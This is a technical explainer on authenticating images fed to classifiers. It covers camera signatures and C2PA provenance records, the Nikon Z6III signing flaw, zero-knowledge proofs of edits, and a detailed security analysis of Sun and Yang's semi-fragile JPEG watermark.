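A detector that catches nearly every attack would have to reject only about one genuine image in 100,000 for half its alarms to be real. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 genuine images with no false alarms. The MNIST test set that Schöttle and colleagues used has 10,000 images. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 per million genuine images.

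Counting alarms won't reveal how often attacks happen either. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the number of false alarms in a million images typically varies by about 100 by chance, so ten attacks would not noticeably change the total.

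## Cameras that sign their images

Passive detectors raise false alarms because they have to estimate what the original image looked like. A camera can remove that need by signing each image as it finishes the file. The receiver then checks whether the file is exactly the one the camera produced. An intact file always passes, so any failure means that something changed on the way.

### Signing and checking

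The camera holds a private key, and the verifier has the matching public key. They use the keys like this:

1. The camera runs the image x through a hash function H, which reduces a file of any length to a short digest, usually 256 bits.
2. It computes a signature s from the digest and the private key.
3. It sends x and s together.
4. The verifier hashes the image it received, x′, and uses the public key to test whether s matches that digest.

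An example with tiny numbers, using an older signature method called RSA, shows how anyone can check a signature without being able to make one. Suppose the public key is the pair (3233, 17), the private key is 2753 and the image's digest is 65. The camera raises 65 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 588, as the signature. The verifier raises 588 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and gets the remainder 65, which matches the digest.

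If an attacker then raises one pixel from 120 to 121, the digest changes completely, for example to 1904. The old signature still decodes to 65, which doesn't match, so the verifier rejects the image. To sign 1904, the attacker would need the private key. Anyone can work out the key in this example by factoring 3233 into 61 × 53, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

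A signature check rejects the image whether the attacker changes one pixel by one level or replaces the whole picture, so it doesn't need an assumed perturbation budget ε, as adversarial training does. An attacker without the key would have to find a different image with the same digest, which takes about 2^256 attempts. An attacker who can prepare both images before the camera signs either needs about 2^128 attempts, which would still take around 10^19 years at a trillion attempts a second. Knowing how the classifier or the verifier works gives an adaptive attacker no advantage.

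### Shared keys and public keys

A message authentication code is just as sensitive to changes, but the camera and the verifier share one secret key. Consider a factory with 200 cameras that send images to one server. The operator can give every camera its own key and store copies of all 200 on the server. A thief who opens one camera gets one key, while an intruder on the server gets all of them and can forge images from any camera. With signatures, the server needs only the public keys, which are useless for forging. (The intruder could still switch off the check or add a public key of their own.)

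Anyone who can check a shared-key tag can also forge one, so it can't settle a dispute between the parties who share the key. An insurer who wants to prove in court that a customer's camera produced a photograph needs a signature.

Codes are usually the better choice for a live feed with one receiver because they take much less computation per frame. In both cases, the camera should keep its key in a chip that can use the key without revealing it. The manufacturer should also avoid putting the same key in every camera of a model, because anyone who extracted it from one camera could forge images from all of them.

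### How C2PA attaches a signed record

A newspaper that receives a signed photograph needs to know whose public key to check it with. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. C2PA records, also called Content Credentials, are embedded in the image file.

Each record, or *manifest*, contains statements called *assertions*. They can give the camera model, list the edits made or hold a small preview. One of them, the *hard binding*, contains a hash of the image data. The signer signs a *claim* that refers to all the assertions, so changing any of them makes the record invalid. Because the manifest is inside the file it describes, the hash has to exclude the manifest's bytes. According to imgkey, an explainer site, the record lists the excluded bytes so that a verifier can leave out the same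 ones.

When somebody edits the picture in a compatible program, the program adds a new manifest with a hash of the new version and keeps the old manifest as history. An editor may remove some details from the old manifest, such as the location of a source who needs protection, but the new manifest must note that something was removed. The editor may not remove the list of edits or the hard binding.

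The camera's signature gives less protection after an edit. The camera's hash was computed from the original pixels, so a reader who has only the edited picture can't check it against that hash and has to trust the editing program's signed statement about what it changed.

C2PA links keys to their owners with X.509 certificates, which also secure websites. A certificate authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to, for example, a particular camera model. A higher authority vouches for the first, and so on up to one that the verifier already trusts. C2PA introduced its official list of trusted authorities with version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). C2PA has since set up a conformance programme that requires signers to use trusted certificates, according to *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026), an announcement from an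 authority that sells them.

An authority can *revoke* a certificate, or declare it invalid before it expires, usually because somebody stole or misused the key. Under version 2.0 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the verifier finds the newest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. After that it checks the assertions, the records of earlier versions and finally the image itself.

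The time-stamp comes from an outside service that signs a record of when it received the signature. If a thief steals a key in June and the key is then revoked, a photograph time-stamped in May is still trustworthy. A date set by the camera wouldn't be reliable, because the thief could turn back the clock. Yet most cameras that sign photographs with C2PA lack these time-stamps, according to the software company quoted in PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026).

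### Stripped and re-encoded files

Many websites shrink or recompress the pictures they receive. If the website also deletes the manifest, the picture becomes an unsigned photograph, and nobody can tell whether routine processing or an attacker removed the manifest. If the website keeps the manifest, the hard binding fails because the image data has changed.

The website can instead sign the new version. Fastly, which delivers images for other websites, sells this as a feature. Its image service removes embedded metadata by default, but *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum* describes a setting that keeps the old record and adds a signed entry each time the service resizes an image or changes its format. The setting supports version 2.4 of the specification, which Fastly describes as the latest.

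Re-signing keeps the record readable, but the reader now relies on Fastly's servers as well as the camera. An attacker who controlled one of these servers could alter a picture and sign it as a routine resizing. A hospital archive that re-signs its scans has the same weakness.

### Signing cameras in late 2026

Adoption is hard to measure. C2PA (2026) claims that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications of Content Credentials". The Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that promotes the standard, gives the same number for its own members in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Joining is much easier than running a live application, so the C2PA claim is probably too high.

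In May 2026, Canon began offering its signing system to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, for two professional camera models. According to Canon's own press release, Reuters had tested both and found that they produced signed records reliably. Sony opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* gives the US price of the camera licence as $24.99 a year, with a separate subscription for the online service. Photographers can use the online service to share a report on the web, which helps when a social network has stripped the record from the picture.

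Apple chose a design outside C2PA. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's servers then turn the data into a finished picture and sign that too. Signing at the sensor should help against the forgery that worried Jang, in which an attacker feeds fake video through the cable between the sensor and the processor.

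Signing is a paid extra on the Canon and Sony cameras, so most photographs probably still have no signature. A website that classifies pictures from the public therefore can't reject every unsigned one, so an attacker who alters a signed picture can remove its signature. A factory that buys its own cameras can require signatures from the start.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00, which added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Nikon (2025) told users that they could "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

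The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines two shots into one picture and lets the photographer choose an existing file from the memory card as the first. Horshack owned two Z6III cameras and had turned on signing in only one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with the non-signing camera, then moved the memory card to the signing camera. He chose that file as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the signing camera produced a
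copy of the other camera's picture with a valid signature. It passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool.

Horshack got the camera to put a valid signature on data that had come partly from the memory card instead of the sensor, without breaking the cryptography. Nikon had announced that images edited in the camera would carry no provenance information, but the firmware apparently treated a multiple exposure as a new photograph instead of an edit.

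In its notice of 5 September, Nikon said only that it had identified "an issue" and suspended the service (reproduced in Nikon Rumors, *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*, 2025). Later that month, Nikon e-mailed registered users to confirm that there was a technical issue on 4 September and that the certificates issued between the launch and the suspension "will be invalidated" (reproduced in Nikon Rumors, *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*). It also warned them that the credentials on their images could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

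Neither message explains the flaw, so the account of how it worked comes from Horshack and the outlets that reported his tests. Some reports simplify that account. For example, heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the foreign file as coming from any camera without C2PA, but Horshack's first test used another Z6III. He later wrote a program that packed any digital image into a file from that second camera, and used it to get a signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

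Revoking the certificates also invalidated the signatures on genuine photographs. Time-stamps would not have prevented this, because the flaw had existed since the service began, so there was no date before which signed photographs could be trusted.

The revocation also took effect unevenly. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, part of the camera's online manual, explains that outside vendors issue the certificates and the camera fetches its own through Nikon's cloud service. A camera that doesn't reconnect after a revocation still shows its certificate as valid. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), such a camera could also keep signing new pictures.

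Those signatures should have failed verification, but the available tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack made them run that check, they rejected his forgeries. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. Nikon could not fix this alone because other people maintain the tools.

What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists the changes in the later firmware 2.01, including fixes for exposure, autofocus and continuous shooting, but none related to signing.

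### What a valid signature proves

The Nikon certificate showed that a key belonged to a Z6III, and the signature showed that this key had signed the data. Neither showed that light from a real scene had produced the picture. To conclude that, a verifier must also assume that the camera signs only what its sensor captures.

That assumption is weakest when the attacker owns the camera. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture that verifies as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA currently gives. An insurer that uses a classifier to assess photographs of damaged cars faces this problem, since each claimant controls the phone. In a factory, the company owns the cameras and the attacker is more likely to be on the network, so signatures work well.

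Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a screen. InfoQ reports that developers raised the same objection to Apple's system. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a display. This makes the simplest forgery harder, but it can't detect a staged accident or a real stop sign with stickers on it. Canon warns that the recorded time of capture can also be wrong, because its cameras take it from their internal clock.

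### Proving that an edit was allowed

News photographers crop their pictures, and classifiers usually need small images. An editor could publish the signed original beside the edited version so that anyone could repeat the edit and compare the results. This doesn't work if the original must stay private, for example because the editor blurred a witness's face.

A *zero-knowledge proof* solves this. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For an original x, a signature s and an edited picture y, the editor proves:

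there exist x and s such that Verify_pk(H(x), s) = accept and y = f(x).

Here f is the permitted edit, such as shrinking the picture to half its width and height. The verifier receives y, f, the public key and the proof, but not x.

To make the proof, a program turns the whole calculation into equations. Suppose f replaces each block of four pixels with their average, rounded down. For pixels of 120, 64, 200 and 33, the sum is 417 and the average is 104, which gives the equation

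120 + 64 + 200 + 33 = 4 × 104 + 1.

The editor proves that there are four hidden values whose sum is 4 × 104 plus a remainder from 0 to 3. Anyone could invent four such values, so the editor must also prove that they belong to an image whose digest the camera signed. This second proof requires a lot of computation, because hash functions mix bits in ways that take a very large number of equations to describe.

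Proofs of this kind allow an edit but check its result exactly. If an attacker changes one pixel of the smaller picture from 104 to 105, the equation no longer holds and the proof fails. A defender can therefore allow resizing and still reject small perturbations.

Proving an edit takes less computation than it used to, but still a lot. PhotoProof, built by Naveh and Tromer in 2016, needed about five minutes to prove an edit to a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. *ZK-IMG* (2022), by Kang and colleagues, extended the method to high-definition images. It also lets an editor publish the proof and a hash of the edited picture first and reveal the picture later, which shows that the photograph existed when the hash was published.

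Datta and colleagues designed VerITAS (2024) for images as large as those from professional cameras. It made a proof for a picture of about 30 megapixels, or 90 megabytes, which has about 1,800 times as many pixels as PhotoProof's. This took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. The time falls to just over three minutes if the signer has more computing power than a camera and prepares the image in a more convenient form. Checking the proof takes less than a second in both cases.

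A narrower system can be faster. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes a signature that stays valid when a JPEG is cropped. It argues that more general systems allow many more kinds of edit but need larger proofs that take longer to verify. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, August 2026) reports proofs that take seconds to make and milliseconds to check. These proofs cover facts in the C2PA record, such as whether the camera was near a certain landmark, and not the pixels. A location is only a few numbers, so these times do not show that an edit to a large photograph can be proved in seconds.

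A proof that an edit was permitted doesn't show that it was harmless. Cropping can remove a pedestrian from the edge of a street scene, so the defender has to limit which crops are permitted. The proof also depends on the camera's signature, so an edited copy of Horshack's pug would have passed too.

An operator who classifies images can often avoid these proofs. If the camera sends the full signed file, the operator can verify it and then shrink it on the same computer. Proofs are useful when the original is secret or too large to send and someone can wait several minutes for each picture. They are far too slow for a camera that produces 30 frames a second.

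### When a watermark is the better choice

Signatures and semi-fragile watermarks fail in different circumstances:

| Event or property | Digital signature | Signature with a proof of the edit | Semi-fragile watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by one level | Verifier rejects | Verifier rejects | Verifier usually accepts |
| Someone recompresses the picture | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts if a proof covers that exact operation | Verifier accepts within the permitted range |
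| A website deletes the metadata | Evidence is gone | Evidence is gone | Evidence remains in the pixels |
| Who can check | Anyone with the public key | Anyone with the public key | Usually only holders of a secret key |
| Effect on the picture | None | None | Small changes to the pixels |

A signature is the better choice when the file should arrive exactly as it left the camera, as in a factory, a news agency's intake system or a hospital archive. Signing doesn't change the pixels, which matters for diagnosis, and the operator doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess how large an attack might be. An operator who recompresses images on arrival can still use a signature by checking it first.

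An ordinary signature won't work if the image is re-encoded somewhere the defender doesn't control. If a messaging app recompresses every photograph, every signature will fail, and the verifier would have to reject all the pictures or ignore the failures. Unless the app signs the new version or supplies a proof, the pixels themselves have to carry evidence that survives recompression. A watermark can do this, but any tolerance for compression also gives an attacker some room to change the picture.

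## A secret watermark in the JPEG coefficients

Recompressing a photograph changes almost every pixel a little, so a mark that has to survive compression must be placed where the effect of compression is predictable. This is possible in JPEG because it shrinks an image by rounding a known set of numbers. In January 2000, Ching-Yung Lin and Shih-Fu Chang published a semi-fragile watermark based on this rounding, and in 2021 Sun and Yang adapted the idea to protect classifiers from adversarial perturbations. Sun and Yang's verifier caught nearly every image from two standard attacks but missed most images from a third, which disturbed the mark about as much as two ordinary recompressions do.

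### How JPEG rounds a block

JPEG separates brightness from colour and cuts each into blocks of 8 × 8 values. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 *coefficients*, each of which measures the strength of one wave pattern. For brightness values p(x, y), the coefficients are:

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ (p(x, y) − 128) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 positions in the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other value. When u and v are both 0, the cosines all equal 1 and the coefficient is eight times the difference between the block's average brightness and 128. Coefficients with small u and v describe slow changes across the block (low frequencies), and those with large u and v describe fine detail.

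JPEG first loses information at the next stage, *quantisation*, where it divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds to the nearest integer and stores the result. With a step size of 12, a coefficient of 100 is stored as 8, because 100/12 is about 8.33. The decoder multiplies 8 by 12 and gets 96.

The quality setting determines the steps. *Watermarking and Digital Signature Techniques for Multimedia Authentication and Copyright Protection* (Lin, 2000) gives the table for quality 50, where the brightness steps range from 10 for some slow patterns to 121 for some fine ones. For a higher quality QF, the program multiplies each step by 2 − 0.02 × QF and rounds the result. A step of 12 at quality 50 becomes 5 at quality 80.

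Lin suggests quality 50 as the lower limit for permitted compression. He cites JPEG's guidance that quality 75 to 95 gives no visible difference and 50 to 75 is merely acceptable.

### A multiple that survives a finer rounding

The watermark depends on a lemma. Suppose a coefficient d is a whole multiple of a coarse step q₀. Rounding d to the nearest multiple of a finer step q < q₀, and then rounding the result to the nearest multiple of q₀, gives d back.

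The lemma holds when q < q₀ because rounding to the nearest multiple of q moves a number by at most q/2. This is less than half the distance between neighbouring multiples of q₀, so kq₀ is still the nearest one. The lemma also holds when q = q₀, because d is then already a multiple of q and doesn't move. Lin first thought that the coarse step had to be strictly larger, and corrected this in his thesis.

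A camera can store one bit in a coefficient by moving it to an odd or even multiple of its quantization step at quality 50. A verifier can recover that multiple exactly after JPEG compression at any quality of 50 or more.

Lin and Chang used the stored bits to describe the picture itself. Their system, SARI, pairs up blocks using a secret key, compares coefficients at the same position in the two blocks, and records which is larger. JPEG rounds both coefficients with the same step, so it can make them equal but can't reverse their order. SARI hides the results in other blocks. The verifier repeats the comparisons and can locate an altered block, then restore a rough copy of it from data hidden elsewhere in the picture. Columbia University's *SARI* lists medicine, insurance, law enforcement and news as possible uses.

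### Hiding and checking the bits

Sun and Yang keep Lin's way of storing a bit but hide secret bits that have nothing to do with the picture. Their encoder does the following in every brightness block:

1. The key selects five of the 16 lowest-frequency coefficients. One serves as a reference, and the other four each carry a secret bit w.
2. The encoder divides the reference coefficient by its quality-50 step and rounds. It takes the second-last or third-last binary digit of the result as the reference bit r, and a secret switch decides which.
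3. For each secret bit, it calculates E = r ⊕ w, which is 0 if r and w are the same and 1 if they differ.
4. It divides the carrying coefficient by its quality-50 step, rounds, and replaces the last binary digit of the result with E.
5. It multiplies by the step again, rounds the coefficient to the finer step of the original JPEG file and saves it.

There are 4,368 ways to pick five coefficients from 16, and the choice can differ from block to block. Sun and Yang chose low frequencies after measuring how the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbed 100,000 blocks. Most of the change was in the first 16 coefficients, so a mark hidden there is the most likely to break.

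The verifier has the key, the secret bits and the switches. It finds the five coefficients in each block, divides them by their quality-50 steps, rounds the results, and reads the embedded digit Ê and the reference bit r̂. It then recovers the secret bit as Ê ⊕ r̂ and compares it with the correct one. If more than 1% of the secret bits across the whole image are wrong, the verifier rejects the image. Otherwise it passes the coarsely rounded version to the classifier. The rounding removes some of any perturbation that the check missed.

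For example, a carrying coefficient might be 100, with a quality-50 step of 12. This could describe a block whose top edge is about 17 grey levels brighter than its average and whose bottom edge is about 17 darker. If the reference rounds to 13, or 1101 in binary, and the switch selects the third-last digit, then r = 1. To hide w = 0, the encoder needs E = 1.

Dividing 100 by 12 and rounding gives 8, or 1000 in binary. Changing the last binary digit to 1 gives 9, and 9 × 12 = 108. If the original file uses a step of 5, the encoder stores 108 as 22 × 5 = 110. The verifier divides 110 by 12, gets 9.17 and rounds to 9. Its last binary digit is 1, which with r = 1 gives the correct secret bit, 0.

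If an attacker lowers the coefficient by 10, it becomes 100 again. The verifier reads 8, whose last binary digit is 0, and recovers a secret bit of 1, which is wrong. Lowering this coefficient by 10 changes no pixel by more than two grey levels. Larger changes can go unnoticed. For example, raising the coefficient by 24 instead takes the integer from 9 to 11, which is also odd, so the verifier recovers the correct bit. Even if an attack scrambles a coefficient completely, the verifier still recovers the correct bit about half the time.

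An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 784 blocks and so carries 3,136 watermark bits. The verifier accepts an image with up to 31 bit errors. An unmarked photograph would have about 1,568 errors, so its chance of passing is negligible.

When Sun and Yang watermarked all the ImageNet validation images, the accuracy of three ordinary classifiers fell by an average of 0.63 percentage points, far less than it usually falls with adversarial training. The marked images typically differed from the originals by 2.75 grey levels per pixel, which Sun and Yang describe as imperceptible. Marking an image took about 0.3 seconds in Python on one processor core. That is nine times too long for a camera that sends 30 frames a second, but a version written for speed or built into a chip should be much faster.

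### Tests on 1,000 photographs

Sun and Yang attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier ResNet50V2 labelled correctly both before and after marking. They used FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. Each attack tried to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label.

They adapted the attacks to suit JPEG files. The attacker works on the full-size picture, keeps fractions of a grey level when decoding it, and saves the result with the original file's steps. Beyond this ordinary attacker, they tested two who adapt to the defence:

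- The JPEG-resistant attacker allows for the compression while calculating the perturbation, so that saving the file doesn't weaken it.
- The bit-preserving attacker changes the picture and then restores every binary digit that the verifier might read.

In the table, "caught" is the share of attacked images that the verifier rejected. "Harmful" is the effective false negative rate, the share that the verifier accepted and that changed the classifier's output.

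| Attack | Ordinary: caught | Ordinary: harmful | JPEG-resistant: caught | JPEG-resistant: harmful | Bit-preserving: caught | Bit-preserving: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 34.1% | 4.7% | 38.4% | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |

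The paper defines "detection rate" as the share of attacked images that the verifier accepts, but its tables make sense only if the rate is the share rejected. The tables give a rate of 0% for the attacker designed to get past the verifier every time, and under the stated definition their 100% entries would mean that the verifier missed every attacked image.

The watermark detects FGSM and PGD well. Even at a budget of 2, FGSM breaks more than 1% of the bits because its changes within a block tend to have the same sign and add up in the low-frequency coefficients. If the signs were random, the changes would typically move a coefficient by only about 2 units, and few bits would flip.

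The Carlini and Wagner results are much worse. The ordinary version got past the verifier about two times in three but did little damage, because saving the file as a JPEG had already disrupted most of the perturbations. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains that quantisation often removes small, fine-grained changes, but more advanced attacks survive it. The perturbations from the JPEG-resistant version did survive, and 253 of the 616 images that the verifier accepted got a different label. Counting the images that the verifier rejected, one attack in four succeeded.

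### No threshold separates the attack from compression

Lowering the limit on the bit error rate catches more of the JPEG-resistant Carlini and Wagner images:

| Limit on bit error rate | Errors allowed at 224 × 224 | Caught | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31 | 38.4% | 25.3% |
| 0.0075 | 23 | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.005 | 15 | 67.5% | 12.3% |
| 0.0025 | 7 | 85.1% | 5.8% |

Recompression also causes errors. Sun and Yang recompressed marked images several times, each time at a random quality of at least 50, and measured the average bit error rate:

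| Recompressions | Average bit error rate | Errors at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00067 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0082 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 66 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 119 |

With the limit at 0.0025, the verifier can tolerate only one recompression. Attacked images also have almost the same rates of wrong bits as images after two permitted recompressions. The rate was above 0.0075 for 54.6% of attacked images and above 0.01 for 38.4%, so the typical attacked image had a rate of about 0.008, compared with an average of 0.0082 for the recompressed images. A verifier that only counts wrong bits can't distinguish the two groups, wherever the operator sets the limit.

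The "guaranteed zero false positive rate" claimed throughout the paper holds only for images that reach the verifier exactly as the encoder saved them. A digital signature could check those images just as well. The guarantee doesn't cover recompressed images, which are the reason for using a watermark.

After three recompressions, the average error is twice the limit, so the verifier would probably reject most untampered images. After two, the average is below the limit, but it doesn't show how many images exceed the limit. If half the images had a rate of 0.002 and half had 0.0144, the average would be 0.0082 and the verifier would reject half the images. Sun and Yang define a measure of the share of recompressed images that the verifier rejects, but never report its value.

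The lemma explains why even one recompression causes a few errors. It covers only one rounding, and the encoder already does one in its fifth step, when it rounds the coefficient to a multiple of the original file's quantization step. Recompression adds a second. Suppose the encoder chooses 84, which is 7 × 12, and the original file has a quantization step of 10. The file then holds 80, and the verifier correctly reads 80/12 as 7. If somebody recompresses the picture at quality 54, where the quantization step is 11, the 80 becomes 77. The verifier then reads 77/12 as 6 and gets the wrong bit, although either rounding alone would have left the bit correct.

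Lin's encoder avoids the first rounding by adjusting the picture until whole-number pixel values give exactly the chosen coefficients. The first compression is then the one rounding that the lemma allows. His verifier reads the coefficients straight from the compressed file, because decoding to pixels and transforming back would add more rounding errors.

Sun and Yang's equations appear to move only the four carrying coefficients to coarse multiples, so compression can also change the bit read from a reference coefficient near a rounding boundary. If that bit is misread, all four secret bits in the block will be wrong.

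### The attacker who keeps three digits

The verifier reads only the last digit of each coefficient that carries a bit and the second-last or third-last digit of the reference coefficient. The bit-preserving attacker doesn't know which of the 16 coefficients carry bits or which one is the reference, but can keep the last three digits of all 16 integers. This causes no errors, so the verifier accepts every such image.

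An attacker who keeps the last three binary digits of an integer can change it only by multiples of 8. The closest values to which a 9, or 1001 in binary, can change are therefore 1 and 17. The coefficient for the block's average has a step of 16, so its smallest change is 8 × 16 = 128. This coefficient is eight times the block's average brightness, so that brightness can change only in jumps of 128/8 = 16 grey levels.

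This also shows why the scheme has a reference bit. If the encoder stored the secret bits directly, the attacker would only need to preserve the last binary digit of each integer. The attacker could then change the average in jumps of four grey levels, well within a budget of 8.

With the reference bit, an attacker with a budget of 8 must leave the integers of all 16 coefficients unchanged. Changing each of the 64 pixels in a block by at most 8 levels can move a coefficient by at most 64 units. For the verifier to read a value eight integers away, a coefficient would have to move by at least seven steps, which is at least 70 units because the smallest of the 16 steps is 10. The verifier's rounding removes any smaller change in these coefficients, so only the part of the perturbation in the other coefficients reaches the classifier. In the tests, that part changed the label in at most 1.5%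 of cases.

That is a low figure for an attacker who knows the method and is never detected, but the test was less demanding than it could have been. The attacker calculated an ordinary perturbation first and restored the digits at the end, which threw away the low-frequency part where most of the perturbation was. A better attacker would plan for the loss and solve:

minimise ℓ(R(x′)) over all x′ within the budget that keep the last three digits of the 16 integers in each block

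Here R is the verifier's rounding, and ℓ is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's label. This attacker puts the whole perturbation into coefficients that the verifier never reads. These are 48 coefficients in each brightness block and all the colour data, since the encoder marks only brightness.

The coarse rounding before classification makes the attacker's task harder but not impossible, because it removes changes much smaller than half a step. At quality 50, the first colour coefficient has a step of 17, so an attacker can shift a block's average colour value by about two levels and the shift will survive rounding. For a fine brightness pattern with a step of 58, a change of half a step alters each pixel by at most about seven levels. Both changes fit within a budget of 8 levels.

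Sun and Yang did not test an attack of this kind, so nobody knows how far above 1.5% it would get. It could do much better, as Carlini and Wagner's second attack on the randomised detector did.

### Larger changes

The tests stopped at a budget of 8. A larger budget only makes an attacker who ignores the watermark break more bits, but the limits on the bit-preserving attacker in the 16 coefficients disappear as the budget grows.

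If there were no limit on how much the image could change, this attacker could replace the whole picture. To hide a cracked casting, the attacker could take a photograph of a sound one and change each of the 16 integers in every block to the nearest value whose last three bits match those in the marked picture. No integer has to change by more than four, and the other coefficients can stay as they are.

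The adjustment adds blocky noise of about 21 grey levels per pixel if the digits of the two pictures are unrelated, and less if both pictures are smooth. The result would look poor, but a large object would still be recognisable, and the verifier would find no errors. The attacker needs no key and no copy of the classifier. This attack follows from the published method, but Sun and Yang, who set out to detect small perturbations, did not try it.

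A second weakness is that the verifier counts errors over the whole image. Replacing a patch of 24 × 24 pixels in a 224 × 224 image affects nine blocks, which carry 36 bits. About 18 of them will be wrong, well below the limit of 31, so the verifier will almost certainly accept the image. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels affects 64 bits and would pass a little under half the time. The patch can be larger in a larger image. An image of 480 × 360 pixels carries 10,800 bits and the verifier allows up to 108 wrong bits, so an attacker could replace an area of roughly 56 × 56 pixels.

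A small patch of an image can contain a crack in a casting or a distant traffic light. It can also contain an adversarial pattern, since an attacker who can choose any pixels within a small area doesn't need to change the rest of the image. Counting errors in each neighbourhood as well as in the whole image would help detect changes this small, because a fully replaced area has about half its bits wrong whatever its size. SARI already looks for altered blocks in this way.

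The tolerance in local checks can also let tampering through. *New Semi-Fragile Image Authentication Watermarking Techniques Using Random Bias and Nonuniform Quantization* (Maeno, Sun and colleagues, 2006) describes what it calls a security hole in SARI, Lin and Chang's system. To allow for noise from different JPEG programs, SARI ignores a pair of coefficients if their difference is within a small margin M of zero. An attacker who paints over an object with a smooth background makes most of these differences nearly zero, so the verifier ignores the painted area.

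They suggest comparing each difference with a secret random number instead of with zero. Suppose two coefficients differ by 30 before the attack and by 1 afterwards, and M is 4. With a threshold of zero, the verifier ignores the pair. With a secret threshold of 12, the difference goes from 18 above the threshold to 11 below it, so the verifier detects the change. The attacker can't keep the differences near the thresholds because only the defender knows them.

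Sun and Yang's mark doesn't have this weakness, because a coefficient that carries the mark must match a random secret bit even when it is zero. But both systems tolerate compression by ignoring some changes, so an attacker who knows either system's rule can choose changes that it ignores.

### Using the same secret for many images

The scheme needs 18 secret bits for each block, or about 14,000 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. In practice, an operator would generate them from a short key. Sun and Yang do not say whether every image gets new bits, and they did not test what an attacker could learn if a camera reused them for every image.

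The paper's equations suggest that the attacker could identify many of the coefficients that don't carry a bit. The encoder moves each coefficient that does carry one to a multiple of the coarse step, then saves it with the finer step. With steps of 12 and 5, positive carrying coefficients can only appear in the file as 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on, while other coefficients can be any integer. A coefficient saved as 1, 3 or 4 therefore doesn't carry a bit.

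From one picture, an attacker can rule out only some positions, because many coefficients are zero and give no information. But if a factory camera keeps the same positions for thousands of pictures, nearly every unused position in a textured area will eventually hold a forbidden integer. The attacker could then try each remaining coefficient as the reference, with each setting of the switch, and keep the combination that gives the same secret bits in every picture. With the positions and the bits, the attacker can put a valid mark on any image.

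Radhakrishnan and Memon found a similar weakness in SARI within about a year of its publication. *On the security of the SARI image authentication system* (2001) shows that an attacker who knows the hidden comparison results for several images marked with one key can get arbitrary images accepted under that key. The attack needs few enough images to be "very practical". It relies on SARI's comparisons, so it doesn't transfer directly to secret bits that are independent of the picture.

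The usual remedy is to derive new secrets for each image from the master key and an image number, as a camera does when it includes a frame number in its authentication tag. The verifier then also needs the image number, which must either be sent with the image or be inferred from the image's position in a sequence.

New secrets would not stop an attacker who can submit images to the verifier and see whether it accepts them. Wu, Zhu and colleagues used such results in *New Attacks on SARI Image Authentication System* to find the pairs of coefficients that SARI keeps secret. The same approach should work against a verifier with a limit of 31 errors. The attacker damages a marked picture until one more wrong bit would cause a rejection, then changes one more coefficient at a time. A rejection shows that the verifier reads that coefficient, and acceptance suggests that it doesn't. With 16 candidates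 in each of 784 blocks, mapping the whole picture takes about 12,500 attempts. Someone watching a conveyor belt could see the results, because rejected parts go to a different place. An operator can make this much slower by limiting how often the verifier checks the same picture.

### Later work

The mark also leaves statistical traces. In *Steganalysis of Semi-fragile Watermarking Systems Resistant to JPEG Compression* (2020), Egorova and Fedoseev trained a simple program to distinguish marked photographs from unmarked ones. The program counts how many low-frequency integers are odd or nonzero, because most integers in an ordinary JPEG are zero and hidden bits make more of them odd.

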